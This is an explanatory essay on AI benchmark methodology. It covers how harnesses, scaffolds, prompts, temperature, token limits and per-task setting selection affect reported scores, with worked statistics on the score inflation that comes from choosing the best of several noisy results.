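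On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness (its term for a scaffold) and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness gives models from every developer the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

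| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter: cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

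The two headline scores are each harness's best result and come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap ranges from 36 points at max to about 80 at low. Extra computation can't explain the gap, since the Provider Adapter runs cost less at every level. ARC Prize makes one run for each score, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may be noise, but noise is very unlikely to explain a gap of at least 36 points in all six rows.

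OpenAI had described the cause in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted older messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

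OpenAI considers discarding the reasoning a fault in the test, because its products keep the reasoning and it trains its models to rely on it. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without developer-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both positions are reasonable because they address different questions. The Standard harness is a fixed setting that measures how models compare when they all use the same interface. The Provider Adapter is a form of per-model tuning, and it measures what a model can do with the features its users normally have. It isn't fitted to the tasks, since neither feature contains information about the games.

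ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, but people can easily drop the labels when quoting the scores. News outlets widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. That is still a large improvement over 7.8%, but more than a third of the published gap came from changing the scaffold.

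In a separate test, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox where it could run its own code, and the model wrote maze solvers, planners and other small programs for individual games. The model, rather than the evaluator, fitted these tools to the task, so the fitting is part of what the model can do. The result still isn't comparable with the human baseline, because the human players couldn't run code.

### How much further scaffold work adds

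The ARC-AGI-3 scaffold left the model without something it depended on. In 2024, METR instead studied how much evaluators gain from improving a scaffold that already works. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that it had not used while developing its scaffolds. The tasks ranged from programming puzzles and server repairs to graduate-level science questions, and METR did not design them as a test of dangerous capabilities. Agents had 500,000 tokens per task.

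METR first kept its simplest scaffold and changed the model version. The raw version of GPT-4, trained only to continue text, scored 5%. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, scored 30%. METR reports the gain as 26 percentage points rather than 25 because the two scores are rounded.

METR then kept the June 2023 version and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's format for messages and tool requests, and added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. The score rose by another 8 points to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points. If the two scores were independent, the margin on their difference would be about 8.5 points,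 so the results are consistent with no gain or with a gain of 16 points.

The study may overstate how much more OpenAI's training mattered than METR's scaffolds, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and a better prompt would probably have raised its score. Still, two ready-made open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. With GPT-4, a poor scaffold seems to have lowered the score more easily than an elaborate one raised it.

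In February 2026, METR published a similar comparison with newer models to test whether scaffolds that developers had optimised for their own models would beat its general ones. It compared each model's time horizon under two scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 ran with Anthropic's Claude Code and with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. GPT-5 ran with Codex and with Triframe, which has the model propose several actions, rate them and carry out only the best.

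METR found no significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct, or between Codex and Triframe. When it repeatedly resampled its data to see how stable the ranking was, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code 32 million tokens per task instead of 8 million barely changed its result. METR also looked for technical faults on tasks where the developers' scaffolds had done much worse than its own. This check could only help the developers' scaffolds, but they still did not do significantly better than METR's.

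Claude Code made a much larger difference on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.22% with CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for that benchmark (Holistic Agent Leaderboard, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*), and 77.78% with Claude Code (Holistic Agent Leaderboard, *Claude Code*). *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the leaderboard's team learned of the difference only when Nicholas Carlini, who had tried the newer scaffold, contacted them. The team confirmed his results, corrected a few grading errors and declared the benchmark solved.

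The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.22% in Claude Code, the same as Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent. Someone who compared these two results would have seen no progress between the models.

Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 no advantage over ReAct on METR's tasks, but a lead of almost 36 points over CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench. The two comparisons used different tasks and different alternative scaffolds. CORE-Agent dates from 2024 and may have suited older models better. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a well-known scaffold brings out a model's full ability, or that a scaffold that worked for the last model will work for the next.

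### Prompts tuned for each model

Benchmarks usually give every model the same prompt. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this puts some models at a disadvantage. They ran six models on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science and medicine. For each model and benchmark, they used automatic optimisers to search for worked examples, and in one case also instructions, that raised the score on separate validation questions.

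The average score was 60.5% with the standard prompt, 66.2% with a fixed prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 66.3% with the optimised prompts. A better fixed prompt therefore achieved nearly all of the average gain without tuning for individual models.

On a benchmark of medical calculations, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 35.3%, but OpenAI's o3 Mini, which already reasons before it answers, only went from 34.0% to 34.2%. Under the standard prompt, o3 Mini had led by 13 points, mostly because it was the only one of the two working through the problem. Most recent models reason without being asked, so this gain is probably smaller for them.

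Tuning can also lower a score. One optimiser reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score on a general-knowledge benchmark from 64.7% to 56.5%. The optimiser had only 35 validation questions for choosing a prompt, and the one it chose did well on those questions but badly on the 1,000 test questions.

Aali and colleagues also report that rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks, but they base this on each model's best prompt, which they chose after the fact by its test score. The optimisers did not use the test questions, however. On the same general-knowledge benchmark, o3 Mini's best score of 78.4% came from an unoptimised prompt, and its other three new prompts all scored below its original 77.1%.

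Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, found larger changes in rankings. They optimised instructions for five anonymised models from 2024 on eight datasets, three public and five from the software company SAP. They used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings before and after tuning. Tau is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses. The average was 0.23, which means about four in ten pairs switched places. On a set of school mathematics problems, the best model after tuning was the smallest whose size they disclosed, with 8 billion parameters.

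These changes are hard to interpret because the optimisers ran only once. Tau also gives a reversal between two nearly equal models the same weight as one between models that are far apart. On one public dataset, the models were already doing very well and gained little from tuning, yet tau was slightly negative. When scores are that close, noise alone can reorder the models. The results show that a ranking from one prompt may not be reliable, but they don't show that the tuned ranking is more accurate.

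Both groups tuned a prompt for each model on each benchmark. All the questions in a benchmark shared that prompt, so this was per-model tuning repeated for each benchmark, not per-task tuning. Neither group tested prompts for long agent runs, though the 2025 joint test by government institutes changed both prompts and tools for agents.

### Choosing a scaffold for each model or each task

Several results suggest that no single scaffold is best for every model, which favours tuning the scaffold for each model over reusing one. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

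In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested the question more systematically and stated his predictions in advance. He ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts per question, on the two easier levels of GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web research and reading files. The first scaffold was ReAct. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, the model has three roles in which it plans the work, carries it out and reviews its progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

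The last scaffold gave one of the best results and one of the worst. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% with it on the harder level, higher than any other combination. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.6% with it on the easier level, 23 points below its score with its best scaffold. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 4 to 6 points between scaffolds, and part of that may be noise, since each gap is between the highest and lowest of three noisy scores.

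The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder level, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. Two problems make this 28-point difference hard to interpret:

- **A software fault:** Anthropic's interface sometimes returned an error that the evaluation software couldn't read, mainly in runs with the two planning scaffolds. The 28 points leave those runs out. If they count as failures, the gap is only 14 points. But leaving them out may make the planning scaffolds look too good, since the error came from fetching web pages and the remaining runs may have involved easier questions.
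- **Different tools:** ReAct had a web browser where the other scaffolds had web search, and it had no text editor. Some of the gap may come from the tools and not from how the scaffolds organised the work.

With the faulty runs left out, Opus 4.7 gained at least as much from a change of scaffold on the harder level as the smaller Claude models did. This did not support Starace's expectation that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, so evaluators can't count on the scaffold's effect going away as models improve.

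There is much less evidence about per-task tuning. Kapoor and colleagues found that scaffolds built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs. The general scaffold was usually cheaper. But the specialized scaffolds were fitted to a whole benchmark, not to individual tasks. The prompt for CORE-Agent, the scaffold built for CORE-Bench, also contains directions for the kind of task it faces, so the comparisons don't separate the effect of a better-suited scaffold from the effect of this extra help.

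Starace came closer to testing whether different tasks within a benchmark need different scaffolds. He predicted that writing a plan first would help most on questions with attached documents, where the order of the steps matters. Across five models and two levels of difficulty, the prediction held in one of ten cases, and it no longer held there when he excluded the runs with the software fault. The test was weak, because only 16 questions had such documents and two of the models already answered all the harder ones correctly with ReAct. He also compared scaffolds by type of question. None of these studies tuned the scaffold for each question.

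## The 2025 joint test by government institutes

In October and November 2024, government institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore each tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. They wanted to learn how to test models together, so they recorded choices such as the temperature, the limit on output length and the prompt, and then compared their results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes two cases in which the scores differed. (The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.)

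The first case was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and the US and Singapore teams used the same eight. Singapore still measured 89.9%, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The teams shared their code and logs, and traced the differences to the token limit and to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's output. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

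In the second case, the three teams got different scores on SQuAD2.0, and each score was correct for its own setting. SQuAD2.0 is a reading test in which some questions have no answer, and its F1 score combines precision and recall. The UK team used basic instructions and no examples, and scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and scored 77.5. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time refining its instructions for this benchmark, and scored 82.7. Because the US team changed both the instructions and the reasoning, the comparison can't separate their effects.

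### The cyber tests

The network held a second exercise in February 2025 and published the first results of a third on 17 July, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). In the third exercise, the institutes tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the part on cybersecurity, to study how much each component of a setting affects an agent's results. The institutes aimed to improve testing methods, not to rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

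*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The cyber part tested two open models, labelled E and F, on 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 from InterCode. In these capture-the-flag tasks, the agent has to find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness or decoding a file. Cybench is much harder than InterCode. The institutes ran a baseline and then changed one component at a time.

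| Component | Baseline | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.55, 0.85, 1.0, 1.15 |
| Token limit per attempt | 2.5 million | 5 million |
| Attempts per task | 10 | Other numbers, estimated from the same runs |
| Prompt | Standard | Two versions with more guidance on reasoning |
| Tools | Bash and Python | Bash removed, or Python removed |

The prompt comparison was an exception. It used a temperature of 1.0 for every run, including its own baseline, so differences in temperature could not affect the comparison.

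The institutes analysed all the runs together using a hierarchical statistical model, which allows for some tasks being harder than others. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Among the components of the setting, only temperature had a significant effect, and only for one of the two AI models. Seah and colleagues call this result somewhat unexpected. The pilot had suggested that small differences in method could matter a great deal.

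### Which model did higher temperatures hurt?

Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which model was affected by temperature. In their statistical analysis, model E's success rate fell significantly at higher temperatures and model F's did not. They report the same pattern in their section on temperature, and in a third analysis E's average InterCode score fell by about 39% between temperatures of 0.55 and 1.15. But in their list of key findings, they write that F declined and E was "largely unaffected". The same sentence appears in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the blog post that accompanied the exercise.

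The evidence favours the first answer, that E declined. Three separate analyses give this answer, whereas the key findings give no figures for their version. The blog post isn't independent support for the key findings, because it appeared before the full report, according to Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"*, and an error in it could have been copied into the report. A mix-up of labels is also plausible, because the full report has a stray "E" in several places where "a" belongs ("with E One-Shot Prompt"), as if someone had renamed the models by search and replace.

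The key findings may still be right about F. According to the text accompanying the chart of success rates, F did best at 0.55, the lowest temperature tested, so it may have lost a little at higher temperatures, too little for the statistical analysis to detect. But E can't have been largely unaffected if it lost more than a third of its score.

E's decline was probably sudden. According to the same text, E did best at temperatures of around 0.85 and 1.0, and in the prompt comparison it averaged 0.675 on InterCode at 1.0. If E scored no higher than that at a temperature of 0.55, a 39% fall would bring it to 0.41 or lower at 1.15, with most of the loss coming after 1.0. An evaluator who stopped at 1.0 would have seen little reason to worry about temperature.

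In the transcripts, E issued about 142% more distinct tool commands per task at 1.15 than at 0.55, but it solved fewer tasks. E also scored lowest on the tasks where it repeated itself most, although this may only mean that hard tasks cause both failure and repetition.

It is less clear why F was stable. F ran with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 64, while E ran with top-p at 1 and no top-k. Seah and colleagues suggest that F's filters may have masked the effect of temperature. The institutes did not run F without the filters or E with them, so the results don't show whether E was more sensitive to temperature because of the model itself or because it ran without filters.

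In the fraud and leakage part of the exercise, South Korea's institute separately tested another model, A, at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1.0, with five runs at each. It found no significant difference in how often the agent behaved safely. This test measured safe behaviour, not capability, and its highest temperature was just below the range where E seems to have got much worse. Two language models graded the runs. In the main test, the same graders had disagreed with human annotators on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, so the temperature test could easily have missed a small effect.

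### Token limits and giving up

On Cybench, E reached the token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts, and F in 19%, but doubling the limit to 5 million tokens barely changed E's success rate. The institutes also used the number of tokens spent on each success to calculate scores under smaller limits. For both models, the gains from more tokens had become small before the limit reached 1 million.

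E spent most of its extra tokens repeating itself. In 55% of its attempts, consecutive reasoning steps had nearly identical wording, compared with 4% for F. In 29%, it made an identical tool call at least three times in a row, compared with 12% for F. The fact that a failed attempt reached the limit is therefore poor evidence that the limit caused the failure.

F usually stopped for a different reason. The scaffold included a tool for giving up, and F gave up, through the tool or in words, in about 40% of its failed baseline attempts, compared with fewer than 10% for E. F seldom used its full 2.5 million tokens, so its results are weak evidence of what it could have done with them. Removing the tool would have been easy to test and might have affected F more than any change in the table, though it might also have left F repeating unproductive steps, as E did. The new prompts made F give up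 somewhat less often in most cases, but its success rate didn't improve.

The institutes recommend using a comparable model to find the point of diminishing returns beforehand, then setting the token limit above it. Their evidence is limited, because they have no results for F on Cybench at 5 million tokens, and on the harder benchmark the finding depends on E alone. In 2026, later models solved some of AISI's cyber tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A limit based on an older model is likely to be too low for a new one that recovers better from its mistakes, so the evaluator should also check that the new model's performance has levelled off.

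### Ten attempts or five

E succeeded in only some of its attempts on 39 of the 79 InterCode tasks, and F did so on 45. With one attempt per task, chance would have decided many of these results. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider pass@k, which suits cases where a single success is enough.

They also found that the uncertainty in the overall success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts were not much better than five. A rough calculation shows why. If E's success rates on those 39 tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the luck of individual attempts adds a standard error of about 1.4 points to the InterCode average with five attempts per task, and 1.0 with ten. The choice of tasks adds about 4 points regardless of the number of attempts, because another set of 79 tasks would have been somewhat easier or harder.

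For a single task with a true success rate of 0.5, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five attempts and 16 with ten. Even ten attempts are therefore too few to choose a temperature for one task, unless success rates differ enormously between temperatures. Five attempts per task may still be enough to compare two models on a whole benchmark.

### New prompts that lowered the scores

The first new prompt told the agent to reason through the problem in steps. The second also included a worked example. On InterCode, E's success rate fell from 0.675 to 0.620 with the first prompt and 0.628 with the second, while F's fell from 0.565 to 0.556 and 0.508. The changes on Cybench were smaller. E's rate fell from 0.105 to 0.090 with the first prompt and 0.100 with the second, and F's fell from 0.082 to 0.077 with the second.

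All of these changes are decreases, but the statistical analysis found no significant effect of the prompt, possibly because it looked for an effect common to both models. It allowed only the effect of temperature to differ between E and F. On InterCode alone, E's drop of 5.5 points with the first prompt looks too large to be chance. E's score varied between passes through the benchmark with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so an average over ten passes has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the baseline varied no more than that, the standard error of the difference is at most 2.0 points, and the drop is about 2.7 times as large. With two models and two prompts to compare, one result of this size is only suggestive.

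The prompts also changed the gap between the models. Seah and colleagues write that E kept a lead of 10–11% on InterCode, but in their averages it led by 11 points with the standard prompt, 12 with the worked example, and only 6.4 with the first new prompt.

None of this tests what a well-tuned prompt could achieve. The institutes wrote several prompts, tried them on model E and picked two, so the prompts given to model F had been chosen using a different model. Both prompts were also generic. Telling a model to think in steps is a much smaller intervention than what the US team did in the pilot, where it refined its instructions for one benchmark and scored more than 9 points above the UK team.

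### Missing tools and broken tasks

When the institutes removed a tool, they took away only the agent's direct access to it. Bash and Python stayed installed on the virtual machine, and the prompt still listed the missing tool. Both agents worked around the restriction, for example by running Python from Bash or Bash commands from a Python script. Success rates fell slightly, and E's fell most when it lost Bash, but the effect was not statistically significant. The test therefore shows that agents can manage with one of two overlapping tools, but not how they would perform without a tool that nothing else can replace.

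The workarounds used many more tokens. Removing Python increased the total on InterCode by 604 million tokens for E and 372 million for F, which Seah and colleagues describe as 13-fold and 120-fold increases. These multiples are doubtful. If 372 million tokens is a 120-fold increase, F originally used only about 3 million in total. That is little more than one attempt at the full limit, yet F reached the limit in about 4% of cases on this benchmark. Perhaps the two analyses counted tokens differently. If the increase is even roughly right, removing a tool could lower scores considerably under a tighter limit. The institutes could not have seen this effect because they changed only one component at a time.

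Faults in the tasks may have lowered the agents' scores more than any of these changes did. In one InterCode task, the prompt called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, both agents failed all ten times, and the institutes found that the virtual machine couldn't reach a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of faults in the environment in 40% of F's failed attempts and 13% of E's. These shares may be too high because one of the keywords, "Timeout", can also appear when an agent's own program runs too long.

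A language model that read the transcripts flagged failed internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest InterCode tasks and in very few of the easy ones. Such scans make mistakes, and the institutes stress that the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways. Even so, some of these tasks may have been hard mainly because the agent was offline, and changing the temperature would not have fixed that. The institutes recommend checking that every task can be solved in the environment provided, and considering whether to exclude tasks that fail repeatedly because of faults. This is their best-supported advice because it rests on specific errors that they found and could explain.

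### How far the data support tuning for each model

The institutes' first recommendation is to run quick sweeps on a handful of representative tasks, and ideally to optimise parameters such as temperature for each model before the full evaluation. E's results support this per-model tuning, because a temperature of 1.15 would have badly understated what E could do. The contradiction over E and F does not weaken this reason, since the two models responded differently whichever one declined.

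The exercise provides less support for fine adjustments, because a quick sweep can identify a terrible setting but not the best of several good ones. If an evaluator runs five tasks ten times each at every temperature, that gives 50 attempts per temperature. With success rates around one half to two thirds, the difference between two temperatures then has a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points. The evaluator would probably notice a drop from 0.67 to 0.41, but not a difference of 5 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 1,500 attempts at each temperature, nearly twice the 790 in a full InterCode run.

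"Representative" tasks may also be a poor choice for a sweep. A task that the model always or never solves gives no information about which temperature is better, and about half of the InterCode tasks were like this for each model. An evaluator would learn more from tasks the model sometimes solves.

The institutes also did not measure the benefit of following the advice, by choosing settings for E and F on some tasks and comparing them with the baseline on others. The baseline temperature of 0.7 already lay between F's best value and E's, so tuning might have gained very little over it. The institutes tried ten of the 90 possible combinations of the values in the table (five temperatures, two token limits, three prompts and three sets of tools), and the best temperature might be different with another prompt.

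The models are also weak by current standards. E succeeded in about a tenth of its attempts on the full Cybench set. According to *Cybench*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt on a 35-task subset. No setting can improve a perfect score, so an evaluator would need harder tasks to repeat the experiment with those models. Seah and colleagues warn that two open models may not represent other families or larger closed models, and that their intervals are wide.

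### Opposite effects behind a small average

The exercise did not test per-task tuning. Its finding that most changes made little difference concerns averages over tasks, so it isn't evidence against such tuning. Suppose that changing from setting A to setting B raises the success rate by 30 percentage points on 20 of the 79 InterCode tasks, lowers it by 30 points on another 20, and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is zero, but an evaluator who knew the better setting for each task would measure an overall success rate 7.6 points higher than with either setting alone.

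In general, let d(t) be the success rate on task t under B minus the rate under A. Using the better setting for each task, instead of A for all of them, gains

average of max(d(t), 0) = ½ × [average of |d(t)| + average of d(t)]

The institutes estimated the last term. The gain from choosing a prompt for each task also depends on the average size of the changes regardless of direction, which can differ widely between two prompts with the same average effect. E dropped 5.5 points with the first new prompt. If that prompt helped on no task, choosing between it and the standard prompt task by task would gain nothing over the standard one. If it added 30 points on ten tasks and took away 30 on about 25, the gain would be 3.8 points.

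Effects can cancel out between models in the same way. The statistical analysis detected E's decline because it allowed the effect of temperature to differ between E and F. It did not allow that effect to differ between tasks, so it could not have detected a group of tasks with higher scores at temperature 1.15.

Such groups are hard to identify with ten attempts per task. If a model has a success rate of 0.5 on a task under both settings, its two observed scores will still differ by about 18 points on average. Results listed by task will therefore seem to show that A works better on some tasks and B on others. To find out whether these differences are real, an evaluator can check whether they are more spread out than chance would produce, or run fresh attempts on the tasks that seemed to change most. The institutes had much of the data for the first check. They plotted E's score on every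 InterCode task at 0.55 and at 1.15, but used the charts to study repeated commands.

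## How choosing the best setting inflates a score

Reporting the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if all the settings are equally good. The size of this selection bias depends mainly on how many attempts each choice is based on. It is therefore large when the evaluator chooses a setting separately for each task and small when they choose one setting for a whole suite.

### Five settings that are equally good

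Suppose an evaluator tries five settings on a task, with ten attempts at each, and the true success rate is 0.30 under all of them. The number of successes under each setting follows a binomial distribution. The best of the five results is at most j only if all five are at most j, so the probability that the best is at most j is the probability that a single result is at most j, raised to the fifth power.

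| Successes (j) | One setting has at most j | All five have at most j | The best has more than j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.008 | 0.992 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.116 | 0.884 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.443 | 0.557 |
| 5 | 0.953 | 0.785 | 0.215 |
| 6 | 0.989 | 0.948 | 0.052 |
| 7 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

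The average of a count is the sum of the probabilities that it exceeds 0, 1, 2 and so on. The last column adds up to 4.71, so the best observed success rate averages 0.47, which is 0.17 too high.

Adding more tasks doesn't remove the inflation. With 79 such tasks, the evaluator makes 79 separate choices, each of which adds 0.17 on average to that task's score. The mean over the suite is still about 0.47, but its standard error is now only about 0.01, which makes the inflated score look precise.

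If the evaluator instead picks one setting for the whole suite, each candidate's score is a mean over 790 attempts, and good and bad luck on different tasks mostly cancel before the evaluator chooses. A simple approximation covers both cases. With m equally good settings and n attempts per setting behind each choice,

inflation ≈ c_m × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where c_m is the average of the largest of m draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two settings, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. For one task, the formula gives 1.16 × 0.145 = 0.169, close to the exact 0.171. For the suite, it gives 1.16 × 0.0163 = 0.019.

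| Attempts per setting behind each choice | 2 settings | 5 settings | 10 settings | 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (one task) | 8.2 | 16.9 | 22.3 | 27.1 |
| 40 (one task) | 4.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 13.5 |
| 160 (one task) | 2.0 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 790 (79 tasks, ten attempts each) | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

These figures are in percentage points and assume a true success rate of 0.30. Quadrupling the number of attempts halves the inflation, while going from five settings to twenty raises it by about 60%. If the best of five settings is chosen separately for each task, reducing the inflation to 2 points would take about 700 attempts per setting on every task.

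The inflation is less extreme in real suites, because luck can't affect the score on tasks that a model always or never solves. In the institutes' 2025 joint test, model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts but not others. If its success rates on those tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, picking the best of the five temperatures for each task, with ten attempts at each temperature, would add about 8 points to F's score even if temperature had no effect.

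Inflation also shrinks when the settings' true rates differ. If the five true rates were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the best observed rate would average 0.56, only 0.06 above the best true rate. An evaluator can't tell from the scores alone which situation applies. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, studied the choice of a model for each question, which is mathematically the same problem. With m options and n attempts at each, the inflation is at most √(ln m / (2n)), or 28 points for five options and ten attempts. This limit is too loose to use as a correction. For Chen's data, with 11 models and 30 answers from each, it is 20 points, and Chen did not subtract it.

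### Inflation in published results

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured the effect of choosing a setting for each task. Two small models answered 198 hard science questions 64 times each. Bahuguna scored the most common of N answers to each question, choosing the best N for that question from seven values between 1 and 64. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 0.342 with a single answer to 0.486.

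The same 64 answers per question were used both to choose N and to score it. Using separate answers as a check, Bahuguna estimates that this overstated the gain by 4 to 5 points, and that 10 to 12 of Qwen's 14 points are real. The inflation is much smaller than in the worked example, probably because each question had 64 answers and votes of different sizes drew on the same answers, so their errors were correlated. Most of the apparent benefit of per-task tuning remained, but making these choices required the answer key.

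With one recorded answer per model, luck can change a score by more than the real gain from choosing the better model for each problem. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) examines the common practice of counting a problem as solved if any model in a group got it right. For one pair of models, this score ranged from 95.2% to 98.0% depending only on which recorded answers the calculation used. The estimated gain from choosing the better model for each problem was 0.58 points.

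*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that the error shrinks as more data is used to make the choice. In these loops, software proposes changes to a system, scores the candidates on a set of test items and carries the best forward. After 19 rounds, the improvement measured on those items exceeded the improvement on 300 separate items by 10.8 points when the set had 16 items, 6.1 points when it had 64 and 1.8 points when it had 256. The 256-item figure comes from fewer runs than the others.

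Leaderboards have the same problem when developers can test several versions and publish only one. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could test many models there privately and withhold the results. They counted 27 models that Meta tested privately in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

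To measure how much luck affects scores, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Part of that gap may be a real difference in quality, in which case releasing the better version improves the developer's product as well as its score. Singh and colleagues also simulated the benefit of testing many versions, but they report conflicting gains of about 100 points for 10 versions in their summary of findings and about 50 points for 20 in the detailed account. They had no access to the scores of Meta's private models, so outsiders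 cannot tell how much the practice raised any published score. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

### Keeping the choice apart from the score

Every reliable remedy keeps the results used to choose a setting separate from the results reported for it. This separation is needed even though changing a prompt doesn't change the model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that prompt design uses separate data to keep the choice of prompt from biasing the final estimate, not to stop the model from learning the answers.

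METR's procedure uses separate tasks for development and testing, which makes the test smaller. Setting aside 20 of 79 tasks for development increases the standard error of the final score by about 16%, and the chosen setting may suit the test tasks less well. This split works for per-model tuning but can't work for per-task tuning, because the best temperature for one task doesn't indicate the best temperature for another.

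Per-task tuning relies on fresh attempts at the same task to avoid this inflation. In the example with five equal settings, the reported score then averages exactly 0.30. Running ten attempts under each setting to choose one, then ten fresh attempts under the chosen setting, takes 60 attempts per task, or 4,740 for the suite, compared with 790 under a fixed setting. The evaluator could instead choose the setting using five of the ten original attempts under each and report the score on the other five. This needs no extra runs, but it makes both the choice and the score less precise.

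Using separate attempts to choose a setting and to score it can underestimate the best setting's success rate. Suppose a task has two settings with true success rates of 0.2 and 0.5. With ten search attempts per setting, the evaluator picks the better one about 92% of the time, so the fresh attempts succeed at an average rate of 0.48. With five search attempts per setting, the average is 0.45. Reporting the higher of the two original ten-attempt scores would give 0.51 on average, which is closer to the true best of 0.50. Taking the maximum inflates the score less when settings differ this much than when they are equal, while a short search leaves the model slightly under-elicited.

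*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) reports that no unbiased estimator exists for the highest of several true averages. The highest observed score tends to be too high. A score from fresh attempts is correct for the chosen setting but, on average, no higher than the best setting's true average. Reporting both scores gives a rough range for what the best setting would achieve.

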